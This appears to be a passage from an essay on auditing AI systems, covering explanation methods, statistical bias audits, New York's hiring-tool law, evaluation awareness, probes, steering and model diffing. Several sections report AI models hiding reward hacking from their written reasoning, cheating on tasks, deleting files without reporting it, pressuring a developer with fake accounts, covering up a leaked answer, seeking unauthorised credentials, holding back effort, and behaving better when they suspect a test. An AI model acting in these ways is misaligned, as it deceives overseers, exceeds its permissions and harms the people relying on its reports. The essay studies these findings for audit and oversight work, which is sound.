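### If an examiner can query the model, does she need the explanations?

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner must be able to submit applications and see the results just to check whether the bank's explanations relate to its decisions. With that access, she can ignore the explanations and test the model for discrimination on data she chooses. With the source code, she could also confirm that the bank had run SHAP properly, but she would still have no correct explanation to compare the output with.

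The argument is persuasive for discrimination, since no provider has a reason to choose the explanation method that best exposes its own bias. It concerns who designs the test, so Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble an explanation method, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. They leave open how much the examiner can learn from queries alone.

Their claim that explanations become "useless" at this point is too strong. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows that explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs. For example, if the model is linear and the provider returns the nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance, an auditor needs only one query to learn whether the model uses a particular input, such as gender. This counterfactual changes every input in proportion to its weight, so an input that the model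 ignores stays the same. For the bank's original applicant, who was 12 points short, the counterfactual would be about £236 more income, 1.77 fewer missed payments and 0.59 more years in the job. This is poor advice, because nobody can have 1.77 fewer missed payments, but it gives the auditor the ratio of the weights.

In the decision tree experiments, the provider revealed the path each case took through the tree. On census data, the auditor needed 11 queries on average to discover that a tree used gender, compared with 248 with random testing. With the largest tree for credit card defaults, the figures were 54 and 905. Needing fewer queries matters if the provider limits or charges for them, but much less if the examiner can run the model as often as she likes.

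All of this assumes that the provider tells the truth. If it might return false explanations, the auditor has to verify them, which can take more work than the explanations save. Ignoring constants, checking the claimed accuracy of an Anchors explanation to within one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 samples, while testing directly whether an input matters in 1% of cases takes on the order of 100. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing without such explanations when the provider is likely to lie. Bordt and colleagues give similar advice.

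A company's explanations are still worth reading because they may reveal evidence against the company. If a bank's explanation shows that gender affected a decision, an examiner can confirm it with two queries that differ only in gender.

Direct queries also depend on the provider's honesty. Yadav and colleagues point out that a provider could answer every query from a different model, and that the auditor could not detect this from the answers. They suggest that the provider give the real model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries instead. The refused applicant can't query the model at all, so the redundancy argument doesn't apply to her.

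### Taking the choice away from the provider

If the problem is that providers choose how to explain their own models, a regulator could make that choice instead. Hinns and colleagues want each sector to agree in advance on the types of model, the explanation method, the ranking rule and which changes an explanation may propose. Providers would publish their settings and computing budgets and use random seeds declared beforehand. An examiner with the code and the model could then check whether the bank followed the procedure.

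In the worked example, a rule that fixed the reference group would stop the bank from switching its explanation between tenure and income. Applicants at different banks would get comparable answers, although the rule would not make either answer the true reason. The bank could still choose among equally accurate models with different explanations, unless the standard also fixed the model. And if the standard prescribed SHAP for a neural network, the applicant would still not learn whether a higher income would help her.

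The timing of an explanation might also help an examiner judge it. An explanation that a bank's developers computed while debugging the model, before anyone had complained, comes from a cooperative setting, so an examiner has more reason to believe it than one the bank computed for a letter of refusal.

### When a language model explains itself

Many current language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text might be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use it to reach the answer.

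Defenders of written reasoning have a good argument for hard tasks. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing down intermediate steps, the information it needs must appear in the text. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), by Google DeepMind's safety team, notes that this doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. In practice they usually can, because models learn from human writing and tend to reason in ordinary language. The argument is weaker for easy tasks. A model that scores a loan application with three inputs may need no written steps, so its real reasons need not appear in the text.

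Training can also make a model's written reasoning a less accurate account of its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high mark without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

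In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the scoring process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although there were only two runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A well-meaning bank could create the same pressure. Suppose its compliance staff review a lending model's written reasons and mark down any that mention the applicant's postcode. Training on those marks might stop the model from using postcodes or only from mentioning them, and the written reasons would look the same either way. To tell the difference, someone would have to change the postcode and see whether the decision changed.

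*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* compares the model's stated reasons with SHAP values. A disagreement between the two is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong, because SHAP may also misdescribe a model this complex.

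## What can testing from the outside establish?

With only black-box access, an examiner can submit two applications that differ only in postcode to a bank's model. If the decisions differ, the examiner can conclude that the model uses postcodes, even if the bank's explanation leaves this out. If the decisions are the same, the postcode may still matter for other applicants. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, and that it may be enough to answer some legal questions.

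### Why query access is the minimum

Like the training data, the training procedure and the structure of the untrained model can lead to many different finished models, so what an auditor finds there is only suggestive. Querying tests the finished model directly. If the bank's model refuses an application but approves the same application from another postcode, the bank can't reply that training might have removed the problem.

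Cen and Alur also give practical reasons for testing from the outside. Queries reveal little about how a model works, which weakens the objection that an audit would expose trade secrets. The auditor can invent cases, so she can test a product before its release. The test also does not depend on the type of model. A regulator could run the same 5,000 invented loan applications through every lender's model, and would not need a new test if a lender replaced its scorecard with a neural network.

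Software is also easier to test than people. To audit a bank's loan officers this way, an auditor would have to gather them, give them test files and trust them to decide as they usually do. Cen and Alur write that an AI system's answers, by contrast, are "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice. That is true of a fixed formula if the bank connects the auditor to the one it really uses, but it is too strong for a model that can recognise a test and might behave differently during one.

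### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical method for deciding whether data contradict an assumption. They write the legal requirement as a function g of the model f, and the model complies if g(f) ≤ 0. If the law lets the approval rates of two groups differ by at most η, then

g(f) = |rate₁ − rate₂| − η.

Suppose the bank approves 60% of 1,000 men and 52% of 1,000 women, all drawn at random from its applicants. The gap is 8 points, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000 + 0.52 × 0.48/1,000), or about 2.2 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 4.3 points. The true gap plausibly lies between 3.7 and 12.3 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With 100 applicants in each group, the margin grows to 13.7 points, and an 8-point gap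 is compatible with a true difference of zero or of 20 points.

Suppose the law tolerates a gap of up to 5 points. The verdict then depends on what the auditor presumes before she sees any data. If she presumes that the bank complies (the "null hypothesis"), she needs enough evidence to reject that presumption. With 1,000 applicants per group and a 5% risk of failing a bank exactly at the limit, she needs an observed gap of about 8.6 points. This bank's observed gap is 8 points, so it passes. If she presumes that the bank does not comply, the bank has to show that its true gap is below 5 points. It can't do that with an observed gap of 8 points, so it fails on the same data.

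For Cen and Alur, the null hypothesis corresponds to a legal presumption, and the evidence needed to overturn it corresponds to the burden of proof. The accepted risk of error determines how much evidence is needed. If the regulator accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm instead of 5%, the auditor would need a gap of only about 7.8 points, and the bank would fail even if it were presumed to comply. Statistics cannot determine which risk is right. A stricter limit on false alarms protects banks that comply but lets more banks that don't comply pass.

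The auditor's presumption also affects how much data the bank will want to hand over. If she presumes compliance, the bank benefits from supplying little, because with 100 applicants per group she could not reject the presumption unless the observed gap reached about 16.5 percentage points. If she presumes non-compliance, the bank benefits from supplying more, because even identical approval rates would not clear it without data on over 500 applicants per group.

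These calculations assume a single comparison. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the bank treats every group alike. Cen and Alur acknowledge this problem and note that it gets worse when auditors reuse the same data or choose new tests after seeing earlier results. However, an auditor who chooses each query based on previous answers can detect a violation with fewer queries.

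### How much queries reveal about causes

An 8-point gap between men and women doesn't show why the gap exists. The men in the sample may have had higher incomes. With black-box access, the examiner can also switch the recorded sex on every application and resubmit it. If approvals barely change, the model is not using sex directly, although it may use something correlated with it, such as part-time work. Queries can therefore establish one kind of causal claim, that changing an input changes the output.

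Outside tests do not show how a model came to treat an input as it does, or whether anybody at the company knew. Cen and Alur describe how, around 2017, Facebook's ranking of posts gave "reactions", such as an angry face, five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Outsiders might have noticed that the feed favoured posts that made people angry, but they would not have learned from queries that somebody had chosen the weight of five or that the company's staff had found a problem with it.

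### Agreeing on what to measure

Two careful auditors can look at the same decisions and disagree about whether they are fair. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* describes a dispute over COMPAS, a US score for the risk of rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The developer replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that the same score implied about the same risk of rearrest in each group.

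A risk score can be calibrated for two groups and still give a high-risk label to a larger share of the people in one group who are never rearrested. In an invented example, two groups have 100 defendants each. In both groups, police later rearrest 60% of the people labeled high-risk and 20% of those labeled low-risk, so the labels are perfectly calibrated. The score labels 60 people high-risk in group A and 30 in group B. Of the people who are never rearrested, 24 of 56 in group A had a high-risk label (43%), compared with 12 of 68 in group B (18%). More testing would make these percentages more precise, but it wouldn't settle which of them should matter in law.

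### What a clean record is worth

Discrimination tests compare rates. Safety tests often look for a failure that should never happen, such as a bank's chatbot revealing one customer's data to another. Suppose an examiner runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. (The usual shortcut is 3 divided by the number of tests.)

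If a chatbot is used ten million times a day, a clean record on 3,000 tests is still consistent with 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests cannot confirm this. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the examiner would need about 30 million clean tests. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses would cause 100 failures a day, and 3,000 tests would have only a 3% chance of catching it.

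The bound also depends on the test inputs resembling real ones. Three thousand rewordings of one question are not 3,000 independent tests. Some faults also appear only in response to a trigger that random inputs will practically never contain. For example, a dishonest programmer could make the bank's model approve any application with a certain eight-character code in the employer field. Testers would have about 2.8 trillion combinations of letters and digits to try.

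Examiners are more likely to find failures if they search for them deliberately, and one reproducible failure proves that the fault exists. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the result depends heavily on who searched. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security startup's public record of safety tests, includes results from contests in which volunteers try to get past models' safeguards. In the contest of November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 succeeded. Nearly three quarters of the participants never succeeded. A regulator who had relied on one of those participants might have concluded that the safeguards worked.

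### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City requires this kind of testing by law. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to mandate published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since 5 July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

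The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, and compares the rates as "impact ratios". If a tool selected 60% of men and 52% of women, the ratio for women would be 52/60, or 0.87. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment regulation, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of discrimination, so this tool would pass even if the 8-point gap were statistically significant. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

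Cen and Alur think black-box access may be all an auditor needs here, because the law concerns outcomes, but they object to its statistical requirements. The city's rules require enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant", but significance describes evidence against a null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that a tool is fair, and it is fair, no amount of data will produce a statistically significant confirmation. The rules don't specify the null hypothesis or the period the data must cover, so an employer that benefits from a presumption of fairness has a reason to supply as little data as it can. Auditors are also not allowed to infer a candidate's missing race or sex, which excludes everyone who left the question blank.

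The audits are also narrow. *Null Compliance* calls them "disparate impact" studies instead of bias audits because they measure only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender. A tool that rejected most applicants over 50 could still have perfect ratios in such an audit.

Enforcement has been a bigger problem than statistics. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he found enforcement "ineffective", partly because of poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the Comptroller's staff identified 17 cases of potential non-compliance at the same 32 companies where the city had identified one. The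 city was therefore missing most of the possible violations at companies it had already checked, although the Comptroller was reviewing the city's work and did not establish that 17 tools discriminated.

The city has since agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Diakopoulos points out that audits only produce information, which other people then have to understand and use. An applicant who doesn't know that a tool screened her is unlikely to look for its audit or to complain that there isn't one.

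### Measuring how often AI agents cheat

Behavioural tests can also cover AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

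Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. A difference that large is informative, and finding it didn't require access to either model's weights. Smaller differences are less certain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, the top of which is close to the 8.0% rate for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

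The 4.1% figure is an average over scenarios that Gray Swan wrote. A company's work may resemble one of them or none, so a company choosing a model can't take 4.1% as the share of its own tasks on which the agent would cheat. The figure also depends on recognising cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, measures cheating in its own tests with a language model that reads everything an agent wrote and did. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases.

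Gray Swan is only partly independent. It pays for its own public tests under a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It publishes results for each model and environment, so others can at least check the averages.

### Comparing matched tasks

Comparing a model's results under different conditions can reveal differences that a single score would not show. In a hypothetical example, an examiner suspects that a model quietly does worse work on safety research. She randomly picks half of 2,000 similar coding tasks to describe to the model as safety research, and describes the rest as research into making AI more capable. The model completes 20% of the first group and 30% of the second, a gap of 10 percentage points, plus or minus about 3.8.

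The design is like changing one entry on a loan application. Because each task gets a randomly assigned description, a gap this large almost certainly comes from the description. A 20% score alone would have been evidence only that the tasks were hard.

The comparison would not show why the description mattered. Training might have discouraged such work, or given the model less practice with tasks described that way. The size of the gap would still matter to an examiner deciding whether to rely on the model for safety research.

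### Does a product behave the same way in use?

Everything so far assumes that the product behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Volkswagen broke this assumption by fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* cites this scandal and a 1990s dispute in which the software company Pendragon accused Sun Microsystems of engineering its results on a speed benchmark.

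A provider that knows the test in advance can cheat on it without a device like Volkswagen's. A bank that had the regulator's 5,000 invented applications could adjust its model until those particular cases came out evenly. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. This makes it harder for providers to prepare for the items, but also for outsiders to judge whether they are good.

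Even an honest test can go out of date. The mix of people applying for loans changes, and applicants fill in the forms differently once they learn what the bank rewards. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* therefore argues that auditing should continue after release. Diakopoulos adds that data donated by real users gives a more realistic picture of what a product does than data from accounts that auditors set up to imitate users.

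A language model may itself recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results from that test are weak evidence of how it will behave for customers.

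A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls a model "evaluation-invariant" if its behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which drew on the model's internals, found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. According to cheema, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An examiner would need to know the direction and size of the effect to correct her results.

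The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better in the investigation that followed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or knew they were being tested. Either cause would produce the same good behaviour in the test, so the results alone can't show which was responsible.

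Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. A developer might dismiss an attack in a test by arguing that the model thought its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the July test and found that the model often reasoned this way, but with invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

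An examiner could try to measure the effect of awareness with another matched comparison, by adding or removing the signs that the model is being tested. This is difficult when the model nearly always suspects a test. If it does so in 96% of 1,000 runs, only 40 runs remain without suspicion. Even with no failures in those 40, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 7%, and those runs may also have been the least tempting ones.

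None of this applies to the bank's points formula, which cannot detect that it is being tested. The more an AI product resembles an autonomous agent, the less an assessor can rely on a clean test result from before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that pre-release testing remains necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in live use and making developers renew their authorisation.

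## What does access to a model's internals add?

An examiner with white-box access to the bank's points formula could do most of her work in a minute by reading the starting value and three weights, which determine the score of every possible application. If the bank used a large neural network instead, she would learn almost nothing from reading its billions of weights. To assess the network, she would have to follow its gradients, change its activations, train it further or compare it with an earlier version.

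Access to a model's internals matters most where outside testing is weak. A model can pass thousands of tests and still have a rare fault, and it may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Casper and colleagues point out that an examiner with only black-box access also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A safe answer may mean that the model is safe, or only that the filter blocked an unsafe one.

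### Searching for failures with gradients

Suppose the bank's network takes 500 inputs, and the examiner wants to know whether small changes to a hopeless application could get it approved. With black-box access, she can change one entry at a time and see whether the score rises. Measuring the effect of every entry takes 501 queries, and she has to measure again after each step, because the effects change as the application changes. With white-box access, a single backward pass computes the gradient for all 500 inputs, with about as much computation as a few queries. She moves every entry slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats the process until the model approves the application or the score stops rising.

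Casper and colleagues describe many black-box searches as slow ways of estimating a gradient that white-box access would provide directly. Text is harder to search than numbers because there is no halfway point between two words, so some programs use the gradient to suggest which words to swap, then run the model to see which swaps work. The inputs they find often look like gibberish that human testers would be very unlikely to type. People are good at finding other failures, such as those triggered by a persuasive request in plain English, so an examiner gains from using both human testers and these programs.

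Gradient-based searches help establish whether a product works safely, but they need the model's score to change as the input gets closer to the one being sought. For example, a dishonest programmer could make a bank's model approve any application that contains an eight-character code. If the score stays flat until all eight characters are right, the gradient is no help in finding them.

### Changing the model's internal state

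The examiner can also alter the activations instead of the application. The network presumably has an internal signal that the code is present, and this signal pushes the score up. She can search for a small change to the activations that turns refusals into approvals, instead of guessing at 2.8 trillion codes. Casper and colleagues think some failures are easier to find this way, because a model's activations represent concepts more abstractly than its raw input does. Activations are also continuous, so this search avoids the difficulty of working with discrete words.

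A failure found by changing a model's activations may be a false alarm, because the examiner may have created an internal state that no real application could produce. Finding no failure is more useful, because if no change up to a certain size causes one, then no input that shifts the same activations by less than that can cause one. But nobody can try every change, so a search that finds no failures is only evidence that none exist. Casper and colleagues cite work on image models in which resistance to internal attacks was a good indicator of resistance to ordinary ones, but they describe the field as still developing.

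Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, in some kinds of model, a dishonest developer can plant a fault that no efficient examination will find, even with full access to the weights. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

### Training the model further

A bank might train its chatbot to refuse requests for other customers' data. Outside tests would then show refusals, but not whether the data are still in the model. An examiner with white-box access can train a copy of the chatbot on a few examples of answering such requests, using invented customers, and then ask it about real ones. If the copy gives their correct details, it must have learned them before this training, because the examples did not contain them.

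Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers almost entirely undid a language model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples. A dormant ability matters most if someone outside the company could revive it in the same way, for instance because the weights have leaked or the provider lets customers train the model further.

Further training can also teach a model something new, so the examiner has to distinguish what the model already knew from what she taught it. Her inference is strong in the chatbot case because nobody could work out a real customer's balance from invented ones. It would be weaker if she trained the copy on hundreds of worked solutions to a task and then found that it could do the task.

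Developers use a related method when they test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the training that makes models refuse, so that it does not mistake a refusal for an inability. Even these versions sometimes hold back. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the document that reports its tests of the model, describes a screening of 2,440 test transcripts in which an automated grader flagged nine for review. In six, the helpful-only version considered refusing but went ahead. In two, its reasoning indicated that it would not try its hardest at part of the task. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have affected the results much.

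### Reading a property with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the network, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total up or down, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it into p, a number between 0 and 1 that is the probability that the property is present.

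If h = (0.5, −1, 2), w = (1.2, 0.3, 0.8) and b = −1, the total is 0.6 − 0.3 + 1.6 − 1 = 0.9, and p is about 0.71. A large model has thousands of activations at each point, but the arithmetic is the same. The examiner collects examples with known labels and adjusts w and b, leaving the model unchanged, until the probe's answers match the labels. She then tests the probe on examples that she kept back.

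Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users' views, to show what a probe could add. An examiner might worry that a chatbot answers questions differently depending on whether the user has said he is liberal or conservative. With black-box access, she can compare the answers in matched conversations. But if 1,000 pairs of answers about tax are the same, she still doesn't know whether answers about immigration would be. With white-box access, she can train a probe to tell the two groups of users apart. If no probe can tell them apart, the model lacks the information it would need to tailor its answers to the user's politics, whatever the question.

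The conclusion depends on some demanding assumptions, including that the probe could have found the information if it was there. Suppose two activations are both +1 or both −1 for conservatives, and have opposite signs for liberals. A probe of the kind above would fail because no weighted sum of the two activations can separate the groups, although multiplying them would separate the groups perfectly. The examiner therefore has to try more flexible probes too, and she needs enough new conversations to test them on. If a probe is right in 50 of 100 new conversations, its true accuracy could be nearly 60%. If it is right in 500 of 1,000, the upper limit falls to about 53%.

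The examiner also has to probe the right activations. When a user writes "I'm a conservative", the activations for the last word will reveal his politics, and the model can use them when it writes its answer. Any chatbot that can answer "What did I say my politics were?" must have kept that information somewhere. A capable chatbot will therefore almost never pass the test if the user states his politics and the examiner probes all the activations. The test makes more sense when the user only hints at his politics, for example by mentioning his home town.

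A probe can succeed even if the model treats everyone alike. For example, a loan model could copy each applicant's sex into one activation and then give that activation a weight of zero in every later step. A probe would read the applicant's sex perfectly, but that activation could never affect her score. To find out whether a model uses what a probe has found, an examiner has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

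Changing a model's activations can help an auditor assess whether a product treats groups lawfully. In the chatbot example, she could shift the activations from the "conservative" pattern towards the "liberal" one and compare the answers about tax. If the answers changed, and equally large shifts in unrelated directions did not change them, she would have evidence of sycophancy.

### Finding features and testing them

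With a probe, the examiner has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder can suggest properties she hasn't thought of. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each list of activations as a sum,

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where the d's are directions from a large learned dictionary and nearly all the a's are zero for any given text. Researchers call each direction a feature, and label it by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

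Features can help explain why a model did something. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a task in which an early version of the model was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer. The model wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. It then submitted that figure without disclosing the leak and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that the breach began as an accident. Features associated with cheating became active only after the answer appeared. The transcript shows the cover-up, but without the features it would be harder to tell whether the overly broad search was deliberate.

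This interpretation depends on the labels, which can mislead. In another case, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials it had no permission to use, and a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Anthropic's researchers then strengthened and weakened the feature, a technique known as steering. Moderately strengthening it reduced the searching, because the model more often declined the task as unsafe. Weakening it also reduced the searching, but then the model did the task by ordinary means. These effects would be hard to predict from the label alone. Anthropic believes the feature represents both the risky act and its bad connotations.

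Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes were better at detecting harmful requests, and the team moved its effort away from sparse autoencoders. Anthropic still used them in 2026, but its April card describes a case they clearly missed. Mythos Preview deleted a test file after being told not to modify any, and a different tool found signs of reasoning about a grader at roughly 10% of the words and symbols in the transcript. The sparse autoencoder showed no feature for this reasoning, perhaps because its dictionary was too small. An examiner can use features as leads but shouldn't be reassured when a feature is absent.

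### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Suppose a supplier updates the bank's model after a regulator has approved it. The examiner can look for what changed instead of starting again. The simplest way is to give both versions the same unfinished task, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and the "base" model it was trained from. Anthropic took transcripts in which the final model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had each version continue. The final model cheated on tasks and went beyond the user's request more often than the base model, but it was slightly less likely to deceive or take destructive actions. Later training had therefore made some problems worse and others better, although Anthropic cautions that it is hard to define how a base model naturally behaves in such a setting.

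Explaining the change from the model's internals was harder. The effect of a given feature often changed during training, so the researchers could rarely trace a change in behaviour to a feature becoming more or less active. In some cases, they had more success searching the training data for commands and phrases from the bad behaviour. An examiner with the weights but not the training data could not have run that search.

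She can also compare the model's old and new weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts the old weights from the new ones and keeps only the largest component of the difference in each weight matrix, on the theory that the hidden behaviour is concentrated there. The researchers tested this on 56 models with planted behaviours that other researchers had trained them not to disclose. It worked much better than earlier methods on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, but little better than the baseline on models that had learned it from example conversations.

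A second method in the same paper did equally well without the weights. It compares the probabilities the two models assign to each possible next word, and brings out words that the new model rarely produces but is more likely to produce than the old one. The paper calls this a black-box method, but Casper and colleagues would class access to output probabilities as grey-box. Some hidden behaviours may therefore be detectable without full access.

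### Suppressing signs of test awareness

When a model nearly always recognises that it is being tested, outside testers rarely see how it would behave if it didn't. An examiner with white-box access can try to suppress that recognition by steering the model's internal activations, then run the same test again.

Anthropic has reported such experiments since its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* in 2025. Its researchers find the relevant direction by recording the activations for pairs of similar prompts, such as one in which an AI agent recognises that it is being tested and one in which it does not, and subtracting one set of activations from the other. They then weaken that direction while the model goes through simulated scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. As a control, they do the same with directions unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station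 and a train leaving it.

The April 2026 experiment used an early version of Mythos Preview. Weakening any of three directions related to testing made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in helping people with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with the directions weakened, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

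The June experiment on Mythos 5 used 200 scenarios, chosen partly because the model often mentioned being tested in them. Its results were less consistent.

| Direction weakened in Mythos 5 | Mentions of being tested | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Behaving differently when observed | Fell significantly | Rose significantly |
| Being monitored | No significant fall | Rose |
| Being tested, as opposed to having a conversation | No more change than with the controls | No more change than with the controls |
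| Five unrelated controls | No consistent change | Changes comparable to or smaller than those in the top row |

The increase in the top row was largest for accepting permissions the model could not verify and for bypassing approval steps. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often still identified the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that test awareness may do more to make the model act on a concern than to make it notice one.

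The last row makes the size of the effect uncertain. An unrelated direction could produce a comparable rise in misbehaviour, so some of the increase may have come simply from disturbing the model. Anthropic also acknowledges that the directions may represent more than test awareness. For example, weakening or strengthening the third may also change how friendly and conversational the model is. The April and June figures cannot be compared directly, because the April experiment changed the activations ten times as strongly.

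*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* provides a cleaner test because the researchers knew how their model behaved in ordinary use. They had trained it to add type hints (notes about what kind of data a piece of code expects) during tests but not in ordinary use. Steering the model against test awareness made it act during a test as it would in use. This shows that the technique can work, but not that an examiner could tell whether it had worked on a model whose behaviour in use she didn't know.

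Test awareness may also have opposite effects in different cases. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes reasoning such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from "the user is testing my boundaries". On a safety benchmark, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning treated the request as a test of ability. An examiner who suppresses test awareness without distinguishing the two kinds may remove a reason to comply in some runs and a reason to refuse in others.

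The latest card, for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, reports how often awareness of being tested appeared to affect the model's behavior, but not by how much. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects this awareness to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, and rose to 43% for Mythos 5.2, as cheema notes.

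### Are these findings post-hoc explanations too?

In one sense, white-box tools also produce post-hoc explanations. A feature label, like a SHAP value, is an account of what a model did, computed afterwards with a separate method. Newer tools resemble explanations even more closely. For its September 2026 card on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activations at a given word into a written description. In one coding session, an early version of the model described the results of a simulation it had never run. According to the autoencoder's description of the activations at that point, the model was "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

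That description was easy to check, because the session had no tools for running code. Test awareness that a model does not mention is much harder to check. In the June card, written descriptions and a probe both distinguished tests from real use, but they agreed only weakly on which tests showed the most awareness. The measures may have picked up different kinds of awareness, or one may have been mostly noise. Bordt and colleagues found a similar disagreement between SHAP and DiCE.

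White-box access does not make every explanation reliable. Casper and colleagues list gradient-based explanations among its benefits, but when Bilodeau and colleagues tested one such method, Integrated Gradients, it predicted how a model would respond to changes little better than guessing would.

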